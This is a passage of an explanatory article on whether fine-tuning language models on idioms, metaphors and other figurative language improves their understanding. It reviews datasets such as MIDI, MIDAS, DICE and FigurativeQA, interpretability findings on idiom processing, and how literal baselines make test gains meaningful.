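# Does training on idioms and metaphors improve language models' understanding of them?

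## What are idioms and metaphors, and how can a language model be trained on them?

Figurative language is wording whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning. Someone who "spills the beans" reveals a secret, and someone who "attacks an argument" criticizes it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text that include many such expressions. Researchers have also given these models figurative training, which means further training on text or tasks chosen for their idioms, metaphors or other figures of speech. Models often score higher on tests of non-literal meaning afterwards. It is harder to tell whether they understand figurative language better, partly because the term covers expressions that people understand in quite different ways.

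### Figures of speech

An idiom is a fixed phrase whose usual meaning a reader cannot work out from its words, such as "kick the bucket", meaning to die. *A Survey of Idiom Datasets for Psycholinguistic and Computational Research* (Flor, Liu and Feldman, 2025) uses a slightly softer definition, because some idioms' words give more help than others in working out the meaning. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to secrets, whereas nothing in "kick the bucket" corresponds to dying. "Flip one's lid" is an intermediate case, because it makes some sense to anyone who pictures anger as steam under pressure.

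A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. According to the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson (1980), the speaker maps a source domain, such as war, onto a target domain, such as argument. "To attack an argument" is a conventional metaphor because so many people have used the verb this way that dictionaries list the sense. A novel metaphor uses a mapping that is new to readers. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The arrested water shone and danced", from an A. S. Byatt novel.

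Novel metaphors are rare in ordinary text. The VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus is a collection of English fiction, news, academic writing and conversation in which annotators marked the metaphorical words. It contains 15,155 metaphorical content words (such as nouns and verbs), and a later team crowdsourced ratings of how novel each one is. By the cut-off used in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026), only 353 of them, about 2%, are novel. The number depends on the cut-off, but a different method, which looks for senses missing from dictionaries, still finds only 409. So training data sampled from everyday metaphor mostly contains word senses that are already in a good dictionary.

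A simile, such as "dew is like a veil", makes a comparison openly, usually with "like" or "as". Removing "like" gives the metaphor "dew is a veil". This is why the Roman rhetorician Quintilian described metaphor as a shortened simile, as *Metaphor Comprehension in Schizophrenic Patients* recounts.

A proverb is a traditional saying, normally a whole sentence, that offers general advice or a general truth. "Barking dogs seldom bite" means that people who threaten a lot rarely do harm, but translating the words alone doesn't convey that lesson. For *WISDOM*, a collection of 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties, Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to explain each proverb in English by stating only its lesson, without mentioning the animals, food or relatives in it.

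Researchers disagree on what counts as an idiom. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) includes proverbs. The dataset in *That was the last straw, we need more* (2023) excludes them because a proverb is often too self-contained for context to change its meaning. Two tests of idiom understanding can therefore contain different kinds of expressions.

### When the context has to decide

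"Break the ice" can describe a host telling a joke to a room full of strangers or a ship's crew in a frozen harbour. Readers need the surrounding words to tell which is meant, so researchers often call such a phrase a "potentially idiomatic expression". *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses short opening sentences to favour one meaning of "kick the bucket" over the other. The phrase means that the man is dying when it follows "His breath rattled after every step", and that he is about to kick a container when it follows "The vending machine ate his coins".

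Some idioms have only a figurative meaning. Flor and colleagues point out that "shoot the breeze" has no sensible literal use, and the annotators for *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (2024) dropped "set eyes on" because they could not make it mean anything except "see". The share of idioms with a literal use varies a lot by language. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIDI, a dataset of 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. About 80% of them have a literal counterpart, including all 300 of the Chinese idioms but only a third of the Yoruba ones. None of the 100 Vietnamese idioms has one, so a model that always assumed the figurative meaning would make no mistakes on them.

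### Stored meanings and fresh ones

Understanding idioms mostly depends on memory. Nobody could work out that "kick the bucket" means "to die" from the words in it, so a learner has to have seen the phrase used or read a definition.

Something similar seems to happen inside language models, which process text through a series of layers. Oh and colleagues put 245 English idioms with plausible literal readings into unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and looked at which next words the model rated as likely. "Old" or "sick" fits dying, while "angry" or "mad" fits an actual kick. They then disabled parts of the model one at a time by replacing each part's output with an average value. Disabling one component of the second layer lowered the combined probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. Disabling the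 same kind of component at the idiom's position from the fifth layer onwards had almost no effect. The main model was small (one billion parameters), but the early layers played the same role in the other models tested. The figurative meaning seems to be looked up almost as soon as the phrase appears, while the literal reading stays available.

According to the Career of Metaphor theory of the psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner, people understand a familiar metaphor such as "My job is a jail" using a ready-made category, since "jail" already stands for any confining place. A novel metaphor has no such category. To understand "Science is a glacier", an example in *Normed dataset for novel metaphors, novel similes, literal and anomalous sentences*, the reader has to compare glaciers with science and find the features that carry over, perhaps being slow, massive or hard to stop.

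Brain recordings give this some support. In *Conventionality matters in Chinese metaphor but not simile comprehension*, novel metaphors produced a stronger electrical response than conventional ones about 400 milliseconds after the word, but similes showed no such difference. If unfamiliarity alone explained the effect, novel similes should have shown it too. The theory is not settled, however, and *Thinking by metaphor, fast and slow* argues that the wider evidence leaves room for categories, comparison and conceptual mapping. This evidence also comes from people, and language models need not use these processes in the same way.

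Training a model on a thousand idioms and their definitions can teach it those idioms, but there is no strong reason to expect this to help much with others. A model can't interpret a novel metaphor by recalling a memorized meaning, so training could help only by giving it practice in mapping one concept onto another.

This contrast is less clear in real examples. Kim and colleagues note that a reader can partly work out the meaning of "every cloud has a silver lining". Momen and Zarrieß found that a word's rarity correlated with its novelty rating at 0.66, more strongly than any of their measures of how unexpected the word was to a language model. A poor score on novel metaphors may therefore be partly due to unusual vocabulary.

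### How a model learns

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a text by giving every possible word a probability (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). It calculates these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters.

Pretraining sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next word throughout a huge body of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable. Llama 3.1 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained on text that contains "every cloud has a silver lining" often enough will complete "every cloud has a silver" with "lining", without any special training. Kim and colleagues use this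 completion test to separate the idioms a model has memorised from those it has not.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, selected dataset. To teach figurative language, the dataset might contain idioms with their definitions, or sentences labeled "literal" or "figurative". In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) fine-tuned four models on about a thousand Arabic poems, training them to write an explanation of each poem.

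Changing every weight in a large model is expensive, so many researchers, Attia and colleagues among them, use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a table $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

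$B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, so training changes $2dr$ numbers instead of $d^2$. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 8$, that is about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the reduction is greater for larger tables. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. In the original experiments, the models' answers were about as good as with full fine-tuning, or better.

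Reinforcement learning works from a score instead of a correct answer to copy. The model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring answers more probable. *M3R-Bench* (2026) applies this to metaphors that span more than one medium, with the reward

$$R = \lambda_f r_f + \lambda_m r_m + \lambda_e r_e + \mathbb{I}[\text{metaphor}]\,(\lambda_t r_t + \lambda_s r_s)$$

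The term $r_f$ checks that the answer has the required format, $r_m$ that it correctly labels the item as metaphorical or not, and $r_e$ that it gives the right sentiment. For metaphors, $r_t$ and $r_s$ measure how closely the target and source in the answer resemble those in a reference answer. The $\lambda$s weight the terms. Training compares each answer's total reward with those of the other answers in its group. An answer that matches the reference for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that matches it for a good reason, so a rising reward cannot by itself show that the model has got better at metaphor.

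Prompting gives a model text to continue, without changing its weights. A zero-shot test gives only the question to a model with no task-specific training, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few solved examples ("two-shot" means two). Attia and colleagues, however, also call their tests of fine-tuned models zero-shot, meaning only that the prompt contained no examples. If few-shot prompting raises the score as much as fine-tuning does, the model probably already had most of the ability and only needed the task made clear.

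Many tests of figurative language use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "She spilled the beans at dinner" implies that she revealed a secret, but not that somebody had to clean the floor. NLI makes scoring easy, but a model can sometimes choose the right answer from surface cues, such as the number of words the two sentences share.

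### What "improved understanding" could mean

Suppose a model scores 70% on an idiom test, is trained on figurative language, and then scores 80%. Several quite different changes could explain the gain.

Training may simply teach the model more expressions. The model learns what "carry coals to Newcastle" means, much as a student learns vocabulary, and this helps anyone who needs that idiom explained or translated. Almheiri and colleagues test this kind of knowledge by asking for an idiom's meaning without context. The gain should be limited to idioms in the training data, though, so a higher score on those idioms is not evidence that the model understands others better.

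Another possibility is that the model has become better at telling figurative from literal use. Before training, it may have correctly interpreted "break the ice" as easing tension, but also applied that meaning to a sentence about a frozen harbour. To test for this, MIDI puts each idiom that has both uses in both kinds of context, and includes the figurative and literal meanings among four possible answers. A model that always chose the figurative meaning would get every figurative item right and every literal item wrong. Training only on figurative examples could push a model towards always choosing that meaning, and a test without literal items would count the change as an improvement.

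The strongest claim is that training builds a general skill at interpreting non-literal language, which extends to expressions the model has not seen and to other figures of speech. Testing this claim requires measuring transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of material that were not in the training data. Attia and colleagues trained models on poetry and tested them on Egyptian idioms. Because a gain could come from extra practice with any kind of Arabic text, they also trained the same models on a control set of 980 ordinary questions about Arabic language and grammar, without the poetry, and compared the results.

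## What do language models know about figurative language before special training?

Researchers have to measure any gain from figurative training against what the model could already do. The strongest models know the meanings of common idioms so well before this training that they have little room to improve. They do much worse at noticing when someone uses an idiom literally, and smaller models often don't know the idioms of languages with little text online.

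### Idioms in 18 languages

Native speakers wrote the example sentences in MIDI, a broad dataset from June 2026. GPT-5 drafted short dialogues, which the speakers corrected, though for Emirati Arabic, Minangkabau and Yoruba they had to rewrite nearly everything. The four answer options are the correct figurative meaning, the correct literal meaning, and a wrong answer of each kind, so random guessing would score 25%.

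Almheiri and colleagues tested nine models zero-shot. They grouped the languages by how much digital text and institutional support each has. Chinese, Japanese and Russian count as high-resource, and Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic as medium-resource. The other twelve, including Kazakh, Tamil and Yoruba, are low-resource. English is not in the dataset. In a separate recall test, they removed the context and asked for the figurative meaning alone. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

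| Model | Recall, high-resource | Recall, medium-resource | Recall, low-resource | In context, figurative use | In context, literal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 93 | 96 | 51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 94 | 84 | 91 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 96 | 87 | 67 | 85 | 52 |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 77 | 54 | 43 | 51 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 71 | 29 | 43 | 52 | 43 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 50 | 30 | 24 | 33 | 28 |

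Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 are proprietary, while the other four models have downloadable weights. Overall, Gemini got 75.5% of the in-context questions right, GPT-5.2 74.4% and Gemma 71.0%. About nine in ten of Gemini's errors were on literal uses, so it has less room to improve on figurative ones than its overall score suggests. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the top scores have probably risen.

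The errors on literal uses have a lot to do with the models' default to the figurative meaning. Given no context and only an idiom's correct literal and figurative meanings to choose from, Gemini chose the figurative one 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 77%. This is a sensible guess, since people mostly use idioms figuratively, but the models often stick to it when the context rules it out. Mixtral, which had almost no preference (49%), did best on literal uses but got only half of the figurative ones right.

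Native speakers answered the same questions for a tenth of the idioms in nine of the languages. They scored 97% on figurative uses and 89% on literal ones, while Gemini scored 95% and 59% on the same items. Part of the gap on literal uses may come from a flaw in the test. The annotators wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, and some options, especially in Japanese, don't quite match the literal meaning in the separate sentence. The flaw affected people too, who scored 78% on the Japanese sentences and 100% on the dialogues. But they still scored 30 points higher than Gemini on literal uses overall, so the flaw can't explain most of the gap.

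Comparing total scores between tiers is misleading for a similar reason. GPT-5.2 got 90% on sentences in medium-resource languages and only 65% in high-resource ones, but the medium-resource questions contain fewer of the hard items, because the Vietnamese idioms have no literal uses and only about half of the Indonesian ones do. Recall scores are easier to compare, and they fall as resources decrease, slightly for Gemini and by 29 points for Gemma.

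The last of the main tests supplied both the context and the idiom's meaning in English. Gemini then scored 98%, GPT-5.2 96% and Gemma 94%. This is an easy version of what Almheiri and colleagues call a test of reasoning, because the prompt states the meaning just before asking for it. A model can succeed by finding the option with the same meaning in the idiom's own language. The scores suggest that these models read the languages well enough and mostly lacked the definitions. The test used only figurative meanings, so it doesn't show whether a model can ignore the definition when the context is literal.

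The low scores of the small open models need more caution. Qwen 3 (4B) averaged 37% in the test with the meaning supplied, but for another experiment in the same paper, Almheiri and colleagues report that it started at between 83% and 98% on the same task, depending on the language tier and type of context. Its recall score in high-resource languages is 50% in one place and 87% in the other. They do not explain the difference, which is too large to be noise. Some of the low scores may reflect how the researchers presented the questions or read off the answers. If so, a small model that seems to start at 31% could improve a great deal in a training study just by learning to answer in the expected format.

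### When a model has memorized an idiom, and when it hasn't

A model that picks the right meaning of an idiom may have seen the idiom many times, or may have worked the meaning out. Kim and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases in May 2025 with MIDAS, a collection of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. They counted an idiom as memorized if the model could supply its last word.

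This only works if the word is hard to guess in other ways. So they dropped very short idioms, idioms whose last word is close in meaning to an earlier one, and idioms that share an opening, such as "back in the day" and "back in the game". They also dropped any idiom whose ending the model could predict from just the few words before it. Of the 9,766 English idioms, between 2,114 and 2,546 remained, depending on the model.

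They then asked for each idiom's meaning, with five options and no context. The wrong options were meanings of other idioms, two with similar wording and two with similar meanings. A model got credit only if it chose correctly three times, with the right answer in a new position each time. The table compares memorized idioms with an equal number of unmemorized ones. The ranges cover all four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B and Aya-Expanse-32B.

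| Language | Idioms memorized (%) | GPT-4o, memorized (%) | GPT-4o, not memorized (%) | Advantage of memorized idioms, all models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67–80 | 96 | 90 | 5–16 |
| Chinese | 70–93 | 93 | 80 | 4–15 |
| German | 45–59 | 92 | 86 | 7–13 |
| Turkish | 22–46 | 86 | 72 | 9–14 |
| Korean | 26–37 | 83 | 73 | 10–14 |
| Arabic | 27–31 | 81 | 74 | 7–13 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every case, ranging from 3.8 points (DeepSeek-V3 in Chinese) to 15.8 (Qwen2.5 in English). It doesn't come only from having the exact words stored, though, because the idioms a model can complete are probably also ones that people use and explain often.

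The memorization rates are a poor guide to which model knows more. GPT-4o had the lowest rate in most languages but usually the best or second-best accuracy. For the two models they ran themselves, Kim and colleagues counted an idiom as memorized if the start of the right word was among the five most probable continuations. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, at least one of five replies had to begin with the right word, which is probably a harder test.

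GPT-4o still correctly answered questions about 72% to 90% of the idioms it couldn't complete. Sometimes it may know the meaning without the exact wording, as many people do. There is also some evidence that models work out meanings from an idiom's words. Each model rated, from 1 to 5, how far an idiom's words give away its meaning. Idioms that GPT-4o answered correctly in English averaged 2.7, against 2.1 for those it got wrong, and the difference went the same way in every model and language. But the ratings come from the model being tested, which weakens this evidence, because a model may rate an idiom as more transparent if it already knows it.

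Adding one example sentence as context helped much more clearly, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 92% in Korean and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. Qwen2.5's accuracy in Turkish rose from 37% to 69%. In English, GPT-4o was already 92% accurate without the sentence and gained less than four points. (The Arabic source had no example sentences.) So a test that gives the idiom alone can make a model look much weaker than it would be in use. Training on definitions may raise the score on such a test without helping as much with idioms in real text.

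Telling Qwen2.5 to think step by step lowered its scores in English, German, Chinese and Arabic but raised them in Korean and Turkish. QwQ-32B, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning, did better than Qwen2.5 in all six languages when it reasoned first. That extra training was not on figurative language, so some gains on idioms can come from other kinds of training.

### When figures of speech become recognizable

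A model can learn to recognize that a sentence is figurative without knowing what it means. *Learning Trajectories of Figurative Language for Pre-Trained Language Models* (Arici, Putelli and colleagues, 2025) traced this ability to recognize figurative language through pretraining. It covered hyperbole (exaggeration, such as footballers who run at 3,000 kilometres an hour), metaphor, oxymoron ("screaming silence") and pleonasm (adding a redundant word, as in "free gift").

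Arici and colleagues used seven English-language models from the Pythia family, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They tested copies of each model that Pythia's developers had saved throughout pretraining. They gave each copy sentences with and without a given figure of speech and recorded the list of numbers the model uses to represent each sentence. They then trained a small separate classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the sentence contained the figure. Training the probe did not change the language model.

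Accuracy is a bad measure here, because a probe can score well even on the numbers from a model with random weights. The researchers therefore also counted how much data the probe needed. They gave it the labelled sentences in growing batches. The first batch costs one bit per sentence, the price of a blind guess between two labels. Each later batch costs less if the probe, trained on the sentences so far, predicts its labels well. The total cost is the codelength, and for $|D|$ sentences the score is

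$$\text{compression} = \frac{|D|}{\text{codelength}}$$

A score of 1 means the probe did no better than guessing, and a score of 2 means it needed half as many bits as guessing.

Probes of the models' last layer scored more than 4.5 for oxymorons and just over 2 for hyperbole. The score for metaphor rose no higher than about 1.6, even after the researchers tried 100 other probe designs and up to four times as much data. The score for pleonasm never exceeded the 1.46 of an untrained model. The oxymoron score may be too high, because a probe could partly pick up a difference in style. GPT-4 wrote the sentences without oxymorons, while those with oxymorons came from an existing collection.

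Nearly all the improvement came in the first 10 billion of almost 300 billion training tokens. After that, the scores mostly stayed flat, and in the last layer of several smaller models the oxymoron score fell. The information was still present in earlier layers. In the 160-million-parameter model, the sixth of twelve layers scored three times as high as the last. The best layers were generally in the middle or second half of the model, and the last layer seems to specialize in predicting the next word.

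The researchers also tested whether models learn figures of speech better from literary text than from plain text. They trained two small models from scratch on about 55,000 books from Project Gutenberg and two more on Wikipedia. The book-trained models did no better. Both kinds scored 1.66 on hyperbole at 70 million parameters and 1.72 at 160 million, and both reached 2.30 on oxymorons. Pythia models of the same sizes, pretrained on The Pile, a much larger and more varied collection, scored 1.77 and 1.90 on hyperbole and 3.72 and 4.94 on oxymorons. The smaller collections had to be repeated during training, the books seven times and Wikipedia eleven times, so the amount of fresh text seems to have mattered more than how literary it was.

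These models are tiny by current standards, and a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it writes. The early plateau also concerns recognition, whereas the meaning of a particular idiom is more like a fact, and Arici and colleagues note earlier work in which factual knowledge built up more gradually. A model can learn early what exaggeration looks like and still need far more text before it comes across "carry coals to Newcastle".

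### What happens inside the model

Oh and colleagues disabled parts of a small Llama model and found that it retrieves an idiom's figurative meaning in its first few layers. They also searched for the attention heads involved. These are small units within a layer that bring information from earlier words to the current one. The model needs them to connect "bucket" with "kick" and so treat "kick the bucket" as a phrase.

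The researchers then disabled one head at a time on the same unfinished sentences, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Each time, they measured the total probability of 20 next words that fit the figurative meaning and of 20 that fit the literal one. They picked the 20 heads that, when disabled, most reliably lowered the figurative total and raised the literal one. Eighteen of the 20 were in the first four layers.

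Next they ran the test in reverse. They copied the activity of these heads, and of the early layers' other main components, from the idiom sentence into the model while it processed "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, the figurative total rose by 0.17 and the literal total fell by 0.29. Copying randomly chosen components changed each by less than 0.01. The effect varied a lot from idiom to idiom, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58.

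From there the two readings take partly different routes. The figurative reading builds up in the middle layers at the word after the idiom ("because"), while the literal reading mostly goes straight from the idiom to the final prediction. When the researchers replaced the information on this direct route with the figurative version, the literal total fell by up to 0.25 and the figurative total rose by up to 0.20.

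The model still retrieves the figurative meaning when an earlier sentence favours the literal reading, such as the one about a vending machine that ate his coins. In these cases, disabling one early component still lowered the figurative total by 0.33. Attention in roughly the fourth to eighth layers then shifted the balance towards the literal reading. Models may do so badly on literal uses partly because the figurative meaning comes first and later layers have to override it. But Oh and colleagues kept only the cases in which context moved the model the right way, so their results don't show what happens when this correction fails.

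*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) found a similar early lookup in Google's Gemma 2-2B with a different method. Gomes compared the model's internal state at the end of "That was easy" with its state at the end of "That was a piece of cake" and of near-copies that aren't idioms, such as "That was a slice of cake". By the fifth layer, the idiom's similarity to "That was easy" was about 0.6, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction, while the near-copies stayed below 0.45. The attention heads connected the idiom's words in the first three layers, almost entirely at its last word, and the meaning formed over the next two or three layers.

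To find which heads mattered for eight English idioms, Gomes replaced the connections between parts of the model, one at a time, with those from the near-copy, and kept the ones whose replacement noticeably reduced the similarity. One head in the third layer mattered for six of the idioms, including "kicked the bucket" and "under the weather", and three heads in the second layer also recurred. He calls these "Idiom Heads".

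The Idiom Heads don't seem to detect idioms in general, however. A head scores how well each earlier word matches the current word, and draws more on the words that score higher. For the main Idiom Head, "bucket" matched "kicked" at 72 but "missed" at only 10, and "music" matched "faced" at 81 but "missed" at 0. If the head had learned one common signal for idioms, words from different idioms should have matched each other too. Instead, the same head seems to handle different idioms through a separate match for each pair of words. If this is typical, it is another reason to expect that learning one idiom does little to help with others. But the matching test covered only four idioms in one model.

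Removing a head can show that the model relied on it for a given sentence, but not that the head holds the idiom's meaning, because it may only pass on information that other parts use. A lack of effect doesn't prove that a head is irrelevant either, since several heads often do overlapping work and another may compensate. Oh and colleagues point out that replacing activations can also put a model into states that never occur in normal use, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works. In their experiments, "figurative" means that the model favours words like "old" over words like "angry", which is a much weaker test of understanding than explaining the idiom.

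Adjusting a model's internal activity without further training has not helped much either. Almheiri and colleagues shifted the activity of two small models towards patterns typical of recall or of reasoning while the models answered MIDI questions. Accuracy rose by less than one point on average, even with the best layer chosen for each language and task.

### Where training has room to help

A model like Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost no room to improve at understanding figurative meanings in languages such as Chinese and Russian, and models that already score high have gained little from figurative training. In English, even GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 90% of the idioms it could not complete.

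Models have much more room to improve in low-resource languages, though how much depends on the model as well as the language. On the full set of Yoruba questions, Gemini scored 80%, GPT-5.2 52% and Gemma 3 24%, which is no better than guessing. In Minangkabau, Gemini scored 86% and Gemma, the best of the open models, 49%. Supplying the definition fixed most of Gemma's errors across the low-resource languages, so training that teaches definitions should help an open model there. The benefit would be extra vocabulary. A researcher would first need to check that the low starting score isn't an artefact of the test.

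The strongest models could improve most on sentences that use idioms literally. They already lean too far towards the figurative meaning, and nothing suggests that more figurative examples would help. Training would have to include plenty of literal uses, such as sentences in which someone kicks an actual bucket.

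## How is understanding tested, and which literal baselines make a gain meaningful?

A model can raise its test score by always choosing the figurative meaning, so what a gain means depends on the kind of question and on the literal material that researchers also score.

### Six kinds of test

In a detection test, the model reads a sentence containing a phrase such as "break the ice" and labels the use as figurative or literal. *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026) treats this as the basic task and adds harder ones. The score is the percentage of correct labels, and guessing scores 50% if the two kinds of sentence are equally common. Detection can show that a model has become better at telling figurative from literal use, but not that it knows the meaning of more idioms, because a model can recognize a figurative use without knowing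 what it means.

In natural language inference (NLI) tests, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another when at least one of them is figurative. The score is again the percentage of correct labels. The model needs to know what the figurative phrase means to judge the second sentence, so a gain can in principle show that it has learned new phrases. But *FLUTE* (2022) warns that surface cues in such datasets let models score close to humans on a dataset's own test items and then fail on items written differently. *FLUTE* covers idioms, metaphors, similes and sarcasm, and includes a written explanation for each item.

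Forced choice offers the model a fixed set of interpretations. Researchers either ask for the letter of its answer or check which interpretation it assigns the highest probability. *LMs stand their Ground* (2023) describes both methods for Fig-QA, a set of 10,256 invented metaphors with two opposite readings each, from *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (2022). The wrong answers determine what a gain can mean. If they are the meanings of other idioms, the test measures vocabulary. If they include the literal reading, and some items use the phrase literally, as in MIDI, the test also measures whether the model can tell the two uses apart. In *It's not Rocket Science* (2021), a model reads a short narrative containing a figure of speech and either picks the more plausible of two continuations or writes its own.

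Free explanation gives no answer options, so a model can't guess its way to a good score. It can reveal new vocabulary, but somebody has to grade the answers. Rakshit and Flanigan (2023), in *Does the “most sinfully decadent cake ever” taste good?*, had models rewrite sentences from Amazon and Yelp reviews in literal words. They checked 100 from each source by hand and accepted a rewrite only if it kept the meaning and left no figure of speech. ChatGPT succeeded on 92% of the Amazon sentences and 88% of the Yelp ones. GPT-3 with a few solved examples scored 89% and 81%. A GPT-3 they fine-tuned on 3,182 sentence pairs from FLUTE scored 80% and 77%, but it started from an older version of the model. Human grading is also noisy. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated that, with typical variation in ratings, the usual design of three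 raters and 100 items can reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of the rating scale.

In a retrieval test, the model gets a sentence and ranks a large collection of texts by how close they are to it in meaning. The score reflects how many of the right texts rank near the top. If the collection contains both paraphrases of an idiom and literal uses of the same phrase, retrieval can measure both vocabulary and the ability to tell idiomatic from literal uses.

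Image tests need a model that can process pictures. *ViPE* (2023) lists several variants, including deciding whether a picture supports a sentence and finding the picture that fits a phrase. A picture of actual beans on the floor makes a good wrong answer for "spill the beans". The score is usually the share of correct choices. A gain can come from better vocabulary, a better grasp of which reading is meant, or better handling of pictures.

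None of these formats alone measures a general skill at figurative language. Measuring that skill requires testing transfer to expressions the model has not seen.

### Four literal comparisons

Researchers can compare a model's score on figurative language with four kinds of literal result, which are easy to confuse but each rule out a different explanation for a gain.

| Literal comparison | What it rules out | What could still explain a gain |
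|---|---|---|
| The same item reworded literally | The model just got better at this type of question | A shift towards figurative answers |
| The same phrase used literally | A shift towards figurative answers | Practice with the task format |
| Ordinary literal tasks | A general improvement, or a gain that damaged other abilities | Any other training data of the same kind might have done as much |
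| Control training on literal data | An effect of training as such | A shift towards figurative answers |

### Rewording the same item

FigurativeQA allows two of these comparisons. Rakshit and Flanigan introduced it with 400 questions in 2022 and enlarged it to 1,000 in 2023. A model reads a sentence such as "The cake was described as the most sinfully decadent ever" and answers a yes/no question, here whether the cake tasted good. Half of the questions are about figurative review sentences, and the other half are about different, originally literal sentences. Rakshit and Flanigan also reworded each figurative sentence in literal language and kept its question unchanged.

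They tested RoBERTa, a small older model that they had fine-tuned on 9,427 ordinary yes/no questions, and ChatGPT with two solved examples in the prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Sentences | RoBERTa, Amazon | RoBERTa, Yelp | ChatGPT, Amazon | ChatGPT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative | 83.4 | 66.8 | 92.6 | 80.6 |
| The same, reworded literally | 93.5 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 83.3 |
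| Other sentences, literal originally | 92.0 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 88.7 |

For RoBERTa, rewording the figurative sentences closed the whole gap, so the figurative wording caused it. On Yelp, ChatGPT scored 8 points lower on the figurative sentences than on the ordinary literal ones, but rewording recovered less than 3 of those points. The rest must come from something else about those questions, such as their subject matter. Comparing only with the ordinary literal sentences would have made the whole gap look like an effect of figurative language. The gap also depends on the prompt. Without solved examples, ChatGPT scored 87.4% on the same figurative Yelp sentences, only about a point below its score on the literal ones.

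Rakshit and Flanigan then trained RoBERTa further on 7,176 questions that ChatGPT had written about other reviews. Its figurative accuracy rose by 12.1 points on Amazon and 25.5 on Yelp, while its literal accuracy rose by only 3.6 and 1.2. This is decent evidence that the model did not just get better at yes/no questions, though its literal scores were already around 90% and had less room to rise. The training sentences also came from the same kinds of reviews as the test sentences, and Rakshit and Flanigan found them much as they had found the figurative test sentences, by searching for words such as "like" and "than". Without a model trained on equally many literal questions about the same reviews, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the figurative content.

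### Using the same phrase literally

FigurativeQA has no literal uses of the same phrases, so it can't show whether a model has only become more likely to assume a figurative meaning. Maggie Mi, Aline Villavicencio and Nafise Sadat Moosavi built DICE to test this in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (ACL conference on computational linguistics, July 2025). They objected that literal uses in earlier collections tend to change the form of the phrase. "The bucket was kicked by him" can only be literal, and a model could learn to recognize that from the grammar. Most of the literal uses in MAGPIE, the largest English collection with 56,622 examples, change the form in this way.

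DICE uses the same phrase, word for word, in its literal and figurative sentences. Mi and colleagues began with 783 English expressions, 680 of them phrasal idioms and 103 noun compounds, and had GPT-4 write three sentences for each that used the exact phrase literally. Four annotators with university training in linguistics removed any sentence in which the figurative meaning still came through, which left 1,033 literal sentences for 402 expressions. For each expression, the researchers then took an equal number of figurative sentences from existing collections. For "against the grain", the literal sentence is about carpenters sanding wood and the figurative one is about a woman who gave in out of duty.

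Thirteen models labelled each sentence as literal or figurative. The researchers ran three wordings of the prompt and averaged the results. Besides accuracy, they used a stricter score. An expression $e$ earns a point only if the model labels every one of its sentences correctly:

$$\text{strict consistency} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} S_e, \qquad S_e = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if all sentences with } e \text{ are right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

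$E$ is the set of expressions. A more lenient version scores the figurative and literal sentences of each expression separately. The table has zero-shot results for eight of the models, in percent. The last three columns count expressions.

| Model | Sentences right | All figurative uses right | All literal uses right | All uses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 88 | 79 | 80 | 60 |
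| Llama 3 (70B) | 87 | 82 | 73 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 69 | 71 | 49 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 77 | 78 | 49 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76 | 83 | 44 | 33 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 70 | 93 | 25 | 22 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 60 | 91 | 13 | 10 |
| Flan-T5-Small (80M) | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

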